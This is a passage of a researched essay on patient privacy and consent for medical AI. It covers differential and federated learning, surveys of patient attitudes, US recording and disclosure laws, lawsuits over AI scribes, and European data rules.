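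Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting how far each record can move the parameters and then adding random noise. Noise that hides one patient also tends to hide patterns that only a few patients share, so people with rare conditions may get worse predictions. *Federated learning, ethics, and the double black box problem in medical AI* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2025) reports that differential privacy tends to make models less accurate and can widen gaps in accuracy between groups of patients and make a model's output harder to explain. It also typically lowers the quality of generated scans. Fredrikson's team simulated trials of warfarin dosing and found that enough noise to stop their attack also increased patients' risk of stroke, bleeding and death.

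Differential privacy does not stop a model from inferring HIV from a low CD8 count, because the model would do that with or without any particular patient's record.

### Federated learning

In federated learning, several hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. A central server sends the current model to each hospital, which trains it on its own patients' records and sends back only the changes to the parameters. The server averages the changes, often giving more weight to hospitals with more data, and sends out the updated model for another round.

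Federated learning prevents the kind of bulk transfer that caused the scandals at the Royal Free and Ascension. But the model changes that each hospital shares can reveal something about its patients, especially if it has few of them, and the finished model can memorise records as any other model can. Gorkhali and Shrestha (2026) warn in *Toward Production-Ready Federated Learning in Healthcare* that the method is not private by default. Hospitals can encrypt the changes or add differential privacy, but many don't have the computing power.

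*Federation Opacity and the Promise of Federated Learning in Healthcare* (Hatherley, Søgaard and colleagues, 2026) argues that the method's main advantage is also a weakness, because nobody can access, analyse or curate all the data behind the model. The paper calls this "federation opacity". If one hospital labels its scans badly and the shared model starts to miss tumours, it may be impossible to find out which hospital was responsible. Someone who broke into one hospital's system could corrupt the model, and the developers could not inspect the data to find the cause. Opacity also makes privacy harder to check. Stibbe's audit compared a model's output with its training records, but in a federation each hospital could do this only for its own patients.

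In *Does Swarm Learning Solve Federation Opacity?*, Bak, Warnat-Herresthal and colleagues (2026) consider swarm learning, in which hospitals exchange model changes directly, without a central server, and a shared ledger records who contributed what. They work on this method themselves but do not claim that it solves the opacity problem. The ledger can show that a hospital submitted a change, but not whether its data was good. They conclude that hospitals need to agree on data standards, checks and responsibilities before training begins.

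### Learning from patients and only serving them

When the hospital runs the man's record through a finished model to get his HIV score, the model's parameters don't change, so another hospital using the same model could learn nothing about him from it. His risk comes from the stored copies of his data, which somebody could steal or misuse, though a company can also delete them. Li and colleagues point to a related option, in which the software looks up information when needed and developers don't train the model on that information. Such a system can still leak records by showing them to the wrong person, but the hospital can remove them.

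If the scribe company trains on his recording, he faces the risk that the model memorises part of it, as well as the risks of storage. Tests so far suggest that this extra risk is small for a large model trained on coded, de-identified records. It is larger if the model generates text, if the company left names in the transcripts, if the model was trained on few patients, or if he said something very unusual. A model that reproduced part of his transcript might also reveal his brother's drinking.

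This risk is also harder to reverse. The company can delete a recording within a week, but the only sure way to remove its influence on the model is to retrain the model without it, and clinics may already have the old version. Further training on other material is not enough. When Li and colleagues trained an existing medical model for a new task, it kept up to 87 percent of its memorised passages, though these came from medical guidelines, not patients' notes.

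Hatherley and Pruski's comparison between AI and an outside laboratory is therefore fairly good for data that a model only processes, but weaker for data that trains it. Even so, a small chance of memorisation is only a modest reason to ask patients' permission. The purpose of the training may matter more to them. In their 2025 paper, Hatherley and colleagues imagine James, who has a history of body dysmorphia and learns that his hospital used his records to train a system that rates patients' attractiveness before and after nose surgery. When he tries to withdraw his consent, an administrator tells him he has no say because the data never left the hospital, but no privacy technology would address his objection to how his records were used.

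They conclude that hospitals may need patients' consent before training on their data, even when no outsider sees it. This is a notable concession from Hatherley, who denies that doctors must tell patients when a decision-support system helps with their care. The paper also gives reasons for requiring less. Many patients accept less control over their data when the research benefits the public, and some ethicists think that people who benefit from past research owe something to future patients. Those reasons apply well to a project like Foresight, but less well to a scribe company improving a product it sells.

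## What patients want to know and what telling them changes

Hatherley's imaginary patient, James, cares a great deal about how his hospital used his records. Surveys, experiments and hospitals' consent records give some evidence about how many real patients would care, and whether hearing about such uses would do them any good.

### Surveys about AI

Mello, Char and Xu cite several surveys in the abstract of *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools*. In one, 60 percent of US adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI. In another, 63 percent said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care. The 60 percent figure may not reflect privacy concerns, since someone could be uncomfortable just because they expect software to make mistakes.

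The 63 percent figure comes from *Public Attitudes Toward Notification of Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (Platt, Nong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,021 US adults in the summer of 2023. Only 5 percent chose "not at all true". The question was easy to say yes to because it mentioned no drawback, such as a shorter conversation with the doctor. It also covered every use of AI at once and didn't mention data.

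An earlier survey that Spector-Bagdady worked on used the same four-point scale to ask people about being notified when someone uses their health information. The average answer was 3.15, compared with 3.39 for AI. People may therefore want to be told about AI slightly more than about uses of their data, which counts against the idea that worry about medical AI is mostly worry about data. But the surveys ran at different times, and the AI survey included an explanatory video, which may have made the subject more vivid.

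Answers also depend on what the AI does. Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 81 percent of US adults thought they should be told when AI analyses scans or makes a diagnosis. The figure was 72 percent for taking notes during an appointment, 64 percent for ordering repeat prescriptions and 56 percent for scheduling. This ranking roughly follows how much each task could affect treatment, not how much data leaves the hospital. A note-taking tool that sends a whole conversation to a company ranks below a scan reader that may send nothing. Many people may not have known that note-taking software works this way.

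Comfort with scribes also varies with the subject of the conversation. YouGov polled 4,039 adults in April 2026 for Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Of these, 48 percent were comfortable with a scribe at a routine health check, but only 29 percent when discussing sexual health, 28 percent for mental health and 23 percent for domestic abuse. The drop probably reflects fear of exposure, because a leak of these conversations would do far more harm, while a scribe isn't obviously more likely to make mistakes in them. People preferred doctors to ask for consent first, and some felt that using a scribe without their knowledge breached their trust.

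### Surveys about data

When researchers ask people directly about sharing data, the answers depend heavily on who would receive it. *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology* reports a British survey of 1,518 adults, in which 84 percent supported public bodies such as universities using de-identified health data to develop AI, but only 57 percent supported commercial research organisations doing so. The data would carry no names in either case, so fear of identification probably doesn't explain the gap. Distrust about secondary use may explain more of it, since 70 percent trusted public bodies not to use the data for other purposes and only 45 percent trusted companies.

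*Health data sharing in Germany* found Germans more reluctant. Only 43 percent would share their health data with public research institutions, and 66 percent were unwilling to share it with technology companies. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* describes British focus groups in which people generally trusted healthcare providers but became uneasy about data leaving clinical systems. They preferred research with a strictly defined purpose to general databases. Contextual integrity would predict these answers.

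People can want to know how their medical information is used without objecting to that use. *Perspectives of Black, Latinx, Indigenous, and Asian Communities on Health Data Use* reports a survey of 199 American adults, 91 percent of whom wanted to be notified if somebody used their medical information to build AI tools. But 64 percent were comfortable with this use, so at least 55 percent must have been comfortable and still wanted to know. The sample is small and covers only these communities. Still, a hospital that assumes notice is only for people who object has probably misunderstood why people want it.

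Privacy isn't always patients' main worry. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* describes a survey that UC Davis emailed to 9,171 patients before it introduced an AI scribe. Of 1,330 comments about possible concerns, 39 percent mentioned the accuracy of the notes and 15 percent mentioned privacy. About a fifth of the patients replied, and those who did weren't representative of the clinic's patients.

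### Patients who leave it to the doctor

People often qualify their answers when they have a chance to explain them. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 heart patients said it was important to hear about every use of AI in their care. But in discussion, some said they didn't need to hear about AI that scheduled appointments.

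Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026), in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, found greater indifference. At a university hospital in Liège, Belgium, 51 men with prostate cancer filled in a questionnaire about a planned AI tool that would help doctors decide who needs a biopsy. Forty-five percent would want to use it, 45 percent were unsure, and 10 percent didn't want it. Sixteen patients then took part in focus groups or interviews. Many saw no need for the doctor to mention AI unless it helped them understand their condition. One, who compared the doctor to a plumber whose tools he never asks about, said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Others disagreed, including a patient who wanted to know when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion.

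This supports Hatherley and Pruski's view of decision-support systems well, though it comes from a few patients, aged 65 on average, most of whom trusted their hospital. It provides little evidence about data flows, because the patients were discussing how a doctor reaches a diagnosis. The wider project also planned to study whether patients would share their data to develop AI, but the paper does not cover that question. The questionnaire did ask the 28 hesitant or unwilling patients about privacy, and most rated it a low or moderate concern. They worried more about losing human contact and about who would be responsible for mistakes.

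In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, one carer would trust a GP more if the GP explained an AI tool, while others assumed that the NHS had tested anything it approved. A heart patient in *Patients’, clinicians’ and developers’ perspectives and experiences of artificial intelligence* wanted to know whether the result was good or bad, and was "not really worried about how that outcome was achieved". In *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, a member of the public in Northern Ireland thought patients should have a choice while hospitals were still testing a tool, but not after it had been shown to work.

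Those patients were all talking about tools that help a doctor reach a result. Patients can trust a doctor to choose her tools and still want to know who else has access to what they say. *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* reports that participants in American focus groups strongly preferred to hear about an AI scribe before the visit, and many asked how the clinic would protect their information.

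Even when patients object to scribes, the reason isn't always their data. In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, a Toronto doctor offered to delete a recording, but the patient still wanted the scribe off. The doctor thought the patient didn't want anyone else to form an opinion of him or write a note about him.

### Giving the same patients more detail

Polls can't show what patients would do with the information. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) came closer by describing an AI scribe to the same patients, first in less detail and then in more. They surveyed 103 patients of NYU Langone in New York who said they had already had a visit with a scribe, recruiting them through a commercial research app and paying each $30 for the hour-long survey. They also observed and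 interviewed 18 clinicians there.

After receiving basic information about the scribe, 84 of the 103 patients (82 percent) consented to its use. After also learning about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, only 57 (55 percent) consented, about a third fewer.

A fall that large suggests that the details were material to many patients, but the survey's design makes this uncertain. The survey presented all the details at once, so nobody can tell whether storage, the companies or the AI features discouraged people. All the patients responded to both descriptions, and reading a longer account of a tool they had just accepted may have made them think something was wrong with it. They also made their decisions on a phone screen, with no doctor waiting for an answer. They averaged 37 years old, spoke English and mostly had degrees, and the team warns that they may not represent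 patients in general.

Other answers suggest that data was at least part of the reason. Three-quarters of the patients (77) were comfortable with their doctor using a scribe, but 61 didn't want their data shared with the company that made it. At least 35 patients must have given both answers, and a scribe that runs on the company's servers can't meet both conditions. Some may have meant only that the company shouldn't use the data for its own purposes. Others had probably accepted the scribe without realising how it works. Nearly all the patients said it was important to their decision to know how the clinic used the audio, where it sent it and who could access it.

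Disclosure can also lower patients' opinion of the doctor. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, randomly assigned 1,276 US adults to see one of four versions of a fictional advertisement for a family doctor and asked them to rate the doctor from 1 to 5. The versions were identical except that three said the doctor used AI, for administration, diagnosis or treatment.

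| Use of AI in the advertisement | Trustworthiness | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|
| None mentioned | 3.88 | 3.61 |
| Administration | 3.66 | 3.32 |
| Diagnosis | 3.62 | 3.16 |
| Treatment | 3.61 | 3.15 |

The effects were small, and the differences among the three AI versions were not statistically significant. Even administrative AI, which wouldn't affect the treatment, made the doctor look less trustworthy. Hatherley could cite this as evidence that aversion to AI is irrational. But the people rating these doctors knew only that they used AI, and a sentence in an advertisement tells patients much less than a conversation in which a doctor explains why she uses a scribe. The result also makes silence harder to defend, because a doctor who doesn't mention AI may be keeping trust that some patients would otherwise withdraw.

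### What patients do in real clinics

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* cautions that the choices people made in its online survey of 3,000 US adults may not match real behaviour. For evidence from real clinics, Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, which had used AI scribes in more than 2.5 million visits. Fewer than 0.5 percent of patients refused them when clinics followed a standard procedure for notifying patients, such as a sign or a verbal explanation.

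Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, examined a more intrusive technology at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida. The hospital asks every admitted patient to agree to cameras and sensors in the room, which can also pick up sound. It tells patients on the consent form that outside partners may use the data, including de-identified data, to develop technology, and that refusing won't affect their care. Of 9,522 patients between January 2025 and February 2026, 95.8 percent agreed and 1.9 percent refused. The hospital had no completed answer from the rest, and it keeps the equipment off without one.

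The form discloses much of what put off the New York patients, yet hardly anyone refused. Godsey and colleagues suggest that people may worry less once they are ill and can see a reason for the monitoring, or that they may sign without reading or fear worse care whatever the form says. They say the consent records can't show whether patients understood what they signed. Black patients refused about twice as often as white patients (3.7 versus 1.7 percent).

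Some evidence suggests that patients who accept a tool don't always want it. *Patient perspectives on clinicians' use of ambient AI scribes* reports a Stanford survey of 2,202 patients after visits in which their clinician had used a scribe. Of these patients, 74 percent would like the clinician to use it again, but 19 percent would not. The survey described the scribe as "secure", which probably encouraged favourable answers.

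| Patients | Decision | Did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lawrence and colleagues' patients | Accept a scribe in a survey, after a brief description | 18% |
| The same patients | Accept it after a fuller description | 45% |
| Stanford's patients | Want a scribe again at the next visit | 19% |
| Godsey and colleagues' patients | Sign a form accepting cameras and sensors | 2% refused |
| Kaiser Permanente's patients | Let a scribe record a real visit after notice | Under 0.5% |

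These figures come from different hospitals and technologies, so they aren't strictly comparable. But it is hard to believe that 19 percent of Stanford's patients would rather not have a scribe while almost no Kaiser patients mind having one. Low refusal rates are therefore weak evidence that patients approve, but much better evidence that telling patients about a scribe won't make it unusable.

None of these studies randomly assigned real patients to receive a brief or a full explanation before a visit, then measured what they understood, whether they refused, and what they withheld. That experiment would tell us more than another poll.

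### Other costs of telling patients

There is better evidence that patients will hold back facts than that they will refuse. Of the New York patients, 52 percent said they would be more likely to censor themselves about illegal activity if a scribe was on, 41 percent about sexual health, and 35 percent about mental health. For a routine physical, 63 percent said the scribe would change nothing. Gerke and Simon's invented patient who kept quiet about drugs therefore seems fairly realistic. Seven of the 17 Toronto doctors also described patients who became more careful about what they said, although the doctors were guessing at the reasons.

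As one remedy, Lawrence and colleagues suggest letting patients agree to the scribe for routine visits but decline it for others, such as mental health assessments.

Patients may also agree under pressure. One New York doctor asked, "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" A patient there suggested that front-desk staff ask instead. This makes refusing easier, but it may turn the question into one more form at registration. Some doctors wanted patients to get the information before the visit and a second chance to decide during it, which Lawrence and colleagues recommend too. Asking can make patients suspicious. One doctor found that some wondered why the question was necessary.

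Telling patients also takes time. A doctor at a walk-in clinic near Toronto estimated that explaining the scribe to a new patient took two to five minutes of a 10-to-15-minute visit. The doctor wasn't confident about answering patients' questions on data storage and access. UC Davis used its survey to prepare for such questions, briefing the scribe's users on security and data retention before they started.

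Notices on paper or online take almost no time, but few people read them. In *Patient trust and readiness for digital health-enabled precision care after heart transplantation*, only 28 of 93 patients said they always read privacy policies, and people tend to overstate how often they do. Health app users in *Self-monitoring of health* cared about privacy but only skimmed the policies, partly because they trusted established companies and partly because the policies were too complicated.

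Asking patients honestly for consent doesn't seem to reduce their trust in the doctor. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-month trial of Abridge's scribe in Hawaii, where clinicians had to get each patient's verbal consent. Among the clinicians who used it most, the share of surveyed patients who said their clinician definitely listened carefully was 92.6 percent before the trial and 93.2 percent during it. The scribe also leaves the doctor freer to listen, so the trial can't separate its effect from the effect of asking, but the results give no sign that patients felt worse about their doctors.

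### What hospitals tell patients now

Hospitals that use scribes mostly seem to tell patients, but in different ways. Lawrence and colleagues reviewed public documents and found that clinicians most often asked aloud at the visit, with written forms the next most common method. The Hawaii group records the patient's consent in the note, but its study did not count refusals. The Mayo hospital goes further, with educational materials and a signal in the room that shows when monitoring is on. Consent there carries over to future stays unless the patient withdraws it, and some patients may forget they gave it.

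Non-disclosure is harder to document, because hospitals don't publish what they don't tell patients. It seems more common with tools that help with diagnosis. Koshmanova and colleagues interviewed 11 Belgian doctors, seven of whom had used AI in practice, and one radiologist feared that mentioning it would make reports less clear. Twelve of the 51 patients didn't know whether AI had played any part in their own diagnosis. Radiologists disagree about whether patients should be told. Of 18 who took part in *From resistance to reliance*, ten thought patients should know about AI and be able to consent, while five saw no need if a radiologist reviewed the result.

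Some hospitals couldn't let patients opt out of certain AI models. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a clinician at the Texas Medical Center couldn't think of a way to switch off certain models for an individual patient, and wondered whether a patient who objected would have to go without care. Some of the study's participants proposed telling patients about such tools without letting them opt out. Patient advocates mostly favoured telling patients, while doctors worried about overwhelming them and about the extra work.

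### What preferences can settle

Hatherley is right that a majority's wishes don't create a duty, and the 63 percent figure alone wouldn't justify a law or a rule of medical ethics. People say yes to information about almost anything when they give up nothing to get it. Some patients in the Liège interviews also didn't want to hear about their doctor's tools, and a rule that forced a conversation on them wouldn't help them.

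But the surveys about data are also evidence of what patients expect. That bears directly on whether a data flow breaches confidentiality, which depends on what a patient is entitled to expect. The New Yorkers who were happy with the scribe but wanted nothing to reach its maker seem to have misunderstood what they had accepted. If many patients share that misunderstanding, a hospital can't claim that they implicitly agreed to the flow, even if few of them refuse. This argument doesn't apply to the man's HIV score, because it stays inside the hospital.

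Patients' expectations don't settle the question either, because a hospital could change them by recording everyone until they got used to it, and that wouldn't make the practice any fairer.

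## What the law requires patients to be told, and by whom

A hospital that secretly recorded every patient would probably break the law in California, but probably not in Ohio or Texas if the doctor knew about the recording. The United States has no general law on telling patients about AI or about the companies that receive their data, so what the man in our example has a legal right to be told depends on where he lives and which tool his doctor uses.

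### What informed consent and HIPAA leave out

Informed consent law probably doesn't require a patient's doctor to mention either tool. Gerke and Simon add that a scribe probably isn't a medical device under federal law if it only transcribes and doesn't analyse patients' records. But the doctrine doesn't stop a doctor from telling patients more than it requires.

HIPAA requires hospitals and clinics to give each new patient a "notice of privacy practices" by the first appointment, post it in the building and on their websites, and try to get a signature showing that the patient received it. The notice must describe how the hospital or clinic uses patient information for treatment, payment and its own operations, with at least one example of each. It must also explain the patient's rights and how to complain.

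The clinic doesn't have to name its business associates in the notice, state how long they keep data, or mention AI. It can describe a scribe company's work in the same general words that cover its billing company. A clinic that started using a scribe last month could therefore probably keep handing out the notice it wrote years ago.

One hospital group may not have updated its privacy notice to cover its AI scribe. As Sisson reports in *Does AI belong in the exam room?*, Sharp HealthCare in San Diego uses Abridge's scribe, and the privacy notice on its website is dated April 14, 2003, the day most clinics first had to comply with HIPAA's Privacy Rule. A Sharp patient who followed Abridge's advice to read the provider's notice would find a document dated fifteen years before Abridge was founded.

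Asking doesn't help much either. Under HIPAA, a patient can ask for a list of the times the clinic disclosed his information in the past six years, but the clinic may leave out disclosures for treatment, payment and operations, which would normally include sending a recording to a scribe company. He can also ask the clinic not to share his information for these purposes, but in most cases the clinic can refuse.

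### Laws on recording

The laws that most clearly require a doctor to tell patients about an AI scribe were written decades before AI scribes existed. The federal Wiretap Act and similar state laws make it a crime to record or intercept private conversations without consent, and let the people affected sue. State laws differ on whose consent is needed.

Federal law and most states allow a conversation to be recorded if one person in it consents. That person can be the doctor, so she can lawfully record the patient without telling him. Some other states require everyone in the conversation to agree, including a brother who came to the appointment with the patient. Anderson, Sinha, Cohen and Jones count 34 states that accept one party's consent and 16 that require everyone's or mix the two rules.

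A doctor in an all-party state can sometimes get consent to record without a signature or a spoken yes. In Washington State, announcing the recording to everyone present counts as getting their consent, provided the recording includes the announcement. The California Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006) that a business can comply by telling callers at the start that it is recording. In practice, these laws often require notification, and someone who hears the announcement and keeps talking has agreed.

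*Kearney* also matters to doctors who see patients by video. A brokerage firm in Georgia, where one party's consent was enough, had recorded calls with clients in California, which required everyone's consent. The court applied California's rule. A doctor in a one-party state would therefore be wise to ask a patient in California for consent before recording a video visit.

The main privacy weakness of recording laws is that a doctor can obey them without explaining where the recording goes. According to Sisson, Abridge suggests that doctors mention "a tool that records our conversation to help me write my clinical note" and ask whether that is okay. This wording is clear and probably sufficient in California, but it doesn't mention that a company will receive the recording, how long the company will keep it, or that it may use a de-identified version to develop its products. A patient who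 agrees may know no more than the New Yorkers who accepted a scribe but didn't want their data to reach the company that makes it.

Public announcements can be even vaguer. According to The Markup's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (2026), Kaiser Permanente's 2024 press release about Abridge described "ambient listening technology" that captures clinical notes, without indicating that it records whole appointments, including mental health sessions.

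Agreeing to a recording doesn't mean agreeing to every later use of it. Gerke and Simon describe *US v. Hollern*, in which a chiropractor's patients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to persuade patients to commit to long courses of treatment, preferably paid for in advance, and was criminally convicted under the Wiretap Act. A hospital that asked patients' permission to record them for writing notes and then let a company train AI on their identifiable recordings would be behaving far less badly, but its patients wouldn't have agreed to that use either.

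Gerke and Simon also warn against solving this with a consent form that covers everything. Such a form would protect the hospital from a wiretapping claim, but patients who read it might well decide to say less.

### The lawsuits over scribes

Since late 2025, patients have sued several American hospital groups over AI scribes. The four cases below all involve Abridge's scribe, and the plaintiffs' accounts are allegations.

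Jose Saucedo sued Sharp in San Diego Superior Court in November 2025. As de Marco reports in *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, Saucedo says he learned of the recording only when he read the notes from a July appointment. He alleges that nobody told him about the recording or gave him a chance to refuse, yet the notes included a statement that he "consented." His lawyers claim that Abridge's software inserted such statements automatically. According to the suit, when he complained, the clinic apologised and told him the recording might stay on Abridge's servers for about a month before deletion.

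If that is true, the false note is worse than the missing question. When a doctor forgets to ask, the patient can point out the mistake. But if the record falsely shows that the doctor asked, the patient looks forgetful or dishonest, and the hospital loses its only way to find out how often its doctors forget.

Saucedo estimates in the suit that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. California allows damages of $5,000 for each illegal recording, so one illegal recording per patient would bring damages to at least $500 million. Saucedo could claim on behalf of the other patients only if a judge certified them as a class. The case was still open when the next suit followed in the spring of 2026, according to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*. Sharp told Sisson that patient safety and privacy were its top priorities and that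 it could not comment on pending litigation.

Three patients filed that next suit, *Washington v. Sutter Health*, in federal court on April 8, 2026, against two Californian hospital groups, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), the patients' lawyers allege that the hospitals had no standard procedure for getting consent, gave doctors no script, and had no reliable light or sound to show that recording was under way. They also allege "upon information and belief," meaning without direct evidence yet, that Abridge's staff or contractors could open the recordings, for purposes that might include improving its models. The patients want the recordings to stop, or at least clear notice and a real chance to refuse.

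The lawsuit against Sutter is a proposed class action, according to Hughes in *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. The patients don't allege any breach of HIPAA, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Platform Illegally Recorded Patient-Clinician Conversations*. A Sutter spokesperson told the journal that Sutter evaluates its technology carefully and uses it in line with the law.

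The patients' claim under California's recording law looks strongest, because that law requires everyone's consent and a medical appointment is clearly private. The federal wiretap claim looks weaker because the doctor's consent alone is normally enough. The patients would probably have to show that somebody recorded them in order to commit a crime or a civil wrong.

The patients also rely on California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act, which generally bars a health provider from disclosing medical information without the patient's authorisation. Their lawyers quote this ban but leave out the exceptions that follow it. One exception lets a provider share information with a company that does its billing, medical data processing or other administrative work, which seems to include writing notes. The company may not then pass the information on in ways that would violate the Act.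 The patients would therefore have a stronger claim under the Act if they proved that Abridge used the recordings for its own benefit than if they proved only that it received them.

Sutter has benefited from a narrow reading of this Act before. In 2011 a thief took one of its computers, which held records of more than four million patients. The Act allows $1,000 for each patient even without proof of harm, so potential damages exceeded $4 billion. In 2014 a California appeals court threw out the claim because the patients could not allege that anyone had looked at the records. Patients suing over a scribe would face the same question of who, if anyone, listened.

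Two more suits became public in November 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, reports a suit over the use of Abridge at Pittsburgh's Allegheny Health Network. The suit relies on Pennsylvania's wiretapping law, which generally requires everyone's consent to record a conversation.

The other lawsuit is against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. Van Alstin reports that the lead plaintiff, a parent of two patients, says nobody told the family that the scribe was on. The complaint is that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products, and that even parents who agreed to the recording were not always told this. The hospital says it strongly disputes the allegations. Van Alstin writes that the case already has class-action status, but he mentions no certification order, and courts usually decide on class status well after a suit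 begins.

Ohio requires only one party's consent to a recording, so the Dayton families can't simply object that nobody asked them, as Californians can. Their complaint is more about what happened to the recordings afterwards, so it is closer to the confidentiality argument. It may also be harder to win, for the same reasons that *Dinerstein v. Google* failed: the patient could not show that sharing his records had caused him a concrete injury.

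### Whether the company is a listener

Much of the remaining legal argument is about whether a company that processes a conversation is a third party eavesdropping on it or is merely providing the hospital with equipment, as the maker of a tape recorder does.

Courts have mostly addressed this in cases about call centres. *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground* (Farley and Saladrigas, 2026) describes *Valencia v. Invoca*, in which a federal judge in California considered software that analysed customers' phone calls. Californian courts disagree about whether a company must use the conversations for its own purposes to count as an eavesdropper, or whether being able to use them is enough. The judge held that ability was enough, found that the customers had also alleged actual use, and let the claim proceed.

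The ethical debate drew a similar distinction between scribe companies and laboratories. Either test depends on whether the company is free to use patients' information for its own purposes. A contract that forbids reuse, and software that makes reuse impossible, should help a scribe company in court as well as reassure patients. Abridge's standard agreement would help it less, because it allows the company to de-identify patients' information. But winning this argument wouldn't settle a claim that the hospital itself recorded the patient without asking.

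A federal court in Illinois reached a different result in *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, a case closer to medicine. A caller objected that RingCentral's phone service used AI to transcribe and analyse calls to dental clinics without her knowledge. In January 2026 the judge accepted that secret listening was a real enough injury for her to sue, whereas Dinerstein had failed to show such an injury. But the judge dismissed her claim, with permission to try again, because the federal Wiretap Act exempts communication services acting in the ordinary course of business. A scribe company would have trouble using this exemption for an in-person visit, since the company doesn't carry the conversation. Farley and Saladrigas expect plaintiffs to prefer states with their own wiretapping laws.

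Later rulings have not settled the matter. Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in California let part of a suit against Otter.ai proceed. Otter.ai's software joins online meetings and transcribes them. The surviving claims include real-time interception, so transcribing speech without storing the audio may not put a scribe company outside these laws. By contrast, California Courts Newsroom's *Novel Privacy Ruling Could Narrow Scope of 'Wiretapping' Statute* (2026) reports that Papa John's, the pizza chain, and its call-centre contractor won a ruling without a trial.

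### A patient who wanted the audio

Gail Raphael was the patient in the dispute over a telehealth recording. Law360 reports that an AI scribe was listening when she last saw her primary care doctor, in March 2026. The Washington State clinic used Microsoft's scribe. She asked for the audio, the clinic refused, and a trial judge ruled for the clinic. According to the American Medical Association, the judge reasoned that the recording serves an administrative purpose and is like a doctor's handwritten notes.

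The comparison is reasonable for a scribe that deletes its audio within days. Clinicians have never had to hand over the scratch notes they used to write up a visit. But the recording contains what the patient said in his own voice, including anything the doctor did not think worth writing down. It is also the best evidence of whether the doctor asked permission before recording. A patient in Saucedo's position would want the recording as proof that the note was false, and he would have about a month to get it.

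Other American courts don't have to follow a trial judge's ruling, and higher courts may see it differently.

### State laws about AI

Several states now require disclosure of AI use itself. California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer that AI generated it and clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer must appear at the beginning of a letter or email and stay visible throughout a chat or video. In an audio message, it must be spoken at the start and the end. The law doesn't cover messages about appointments and bills.

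The disclaimer isn't necessary if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message. This exempts the portal replies that Mello, Char and Xu would tell patients about, as long as a clinician checks them. The requirement doesn't apply to AI scribes either, because a doctor reviews their notes and the notes aren't messages to the patient. The exemption gives clinics a good reason to have a clinician check AI messages, which probably protects patients better than a disclaimer would. Gerke and Simon make clear that it also leaves XY's doctor with no duty to disclose.

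Texas Senate Bill 1188, one of two relevant laws the state passed in 2025, has been in force since September of that year. It allows health practitioners to use AI for diagnostic purposes, including recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment based on the patient's record. Practitioners must review the records that the AI creates and disclose their use of AI to their patients. The statute doesn't prescribe wording or timing for the disclosure, and it makes no exception for tools that a doctor can overrule.

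House Bill 149, in force since January 2026, mainly requires government agencies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system. When such a system is used in health care, the provider must tell the patient by the date of the first treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. It is unclear how far this rule applies to private clinics, because it refers back to systems that agencies make available. The disclosure must be in plain language but can be given through a hyperlink, so patients may not read it.

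If the man lived in Texas, his doctor would probably have to tell him about the HIV score, because it recommends treatment based on his record. She would probably not have to tell him about the scribe, since taking notes isn't diagnosis and Texas requires only one party's consent to recording. He would then learn about the tool that kept his information in the hospital, but not the one that sent his conversation to a company. Hatherley would object to telling him about the score, and anyone who cares about confidentiality would object to not telling him about the scribe.

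Illinois has a law that fits scribes much better, but it covers only therapy. Since August 2025, a licensed therapist who uses AI to help with a recorded or transcribed session must tell the client in writing that she will use AI and for what specific purpose. The client must agree in writing and can withdraw later. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement, so the therapist can't rely on front-desk forms. She still doesn't have to name the company or say how long it keeps the transcript, although the "specific purpose" she must disclose could arguably include improving a product.

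Since 2025, Utah has required state-licensed professionals to disclose when a client is interacting with generative AI in a high-risk way, which includes collecting health information. This clearly covers a chatbot that takes a patient's history, but it may not cover an AI scribe that records a visit in the background, because the patient is arguably not interacting with it.

### Europe and Britain

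Under the GDPR, a European hospital that collects information from a patient must tell the patient who is responsible for it, what it will be used for, the legal basis for using it, how long the hospital will keep it, and who will receive it. Recipients include contractors such as a scribe company, though the hospital may describe them by category. The same duties apply in Britain. A hospital that used AI to write notes or calculate a patient's HIV risk would have to explain to patients what it did with their information, as it would without AI.

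Even where a hospital must tell patients about an AI scribe, the GDPR doesn't generally require it to ask for their consent, because it can usually process health data as needed for their care.

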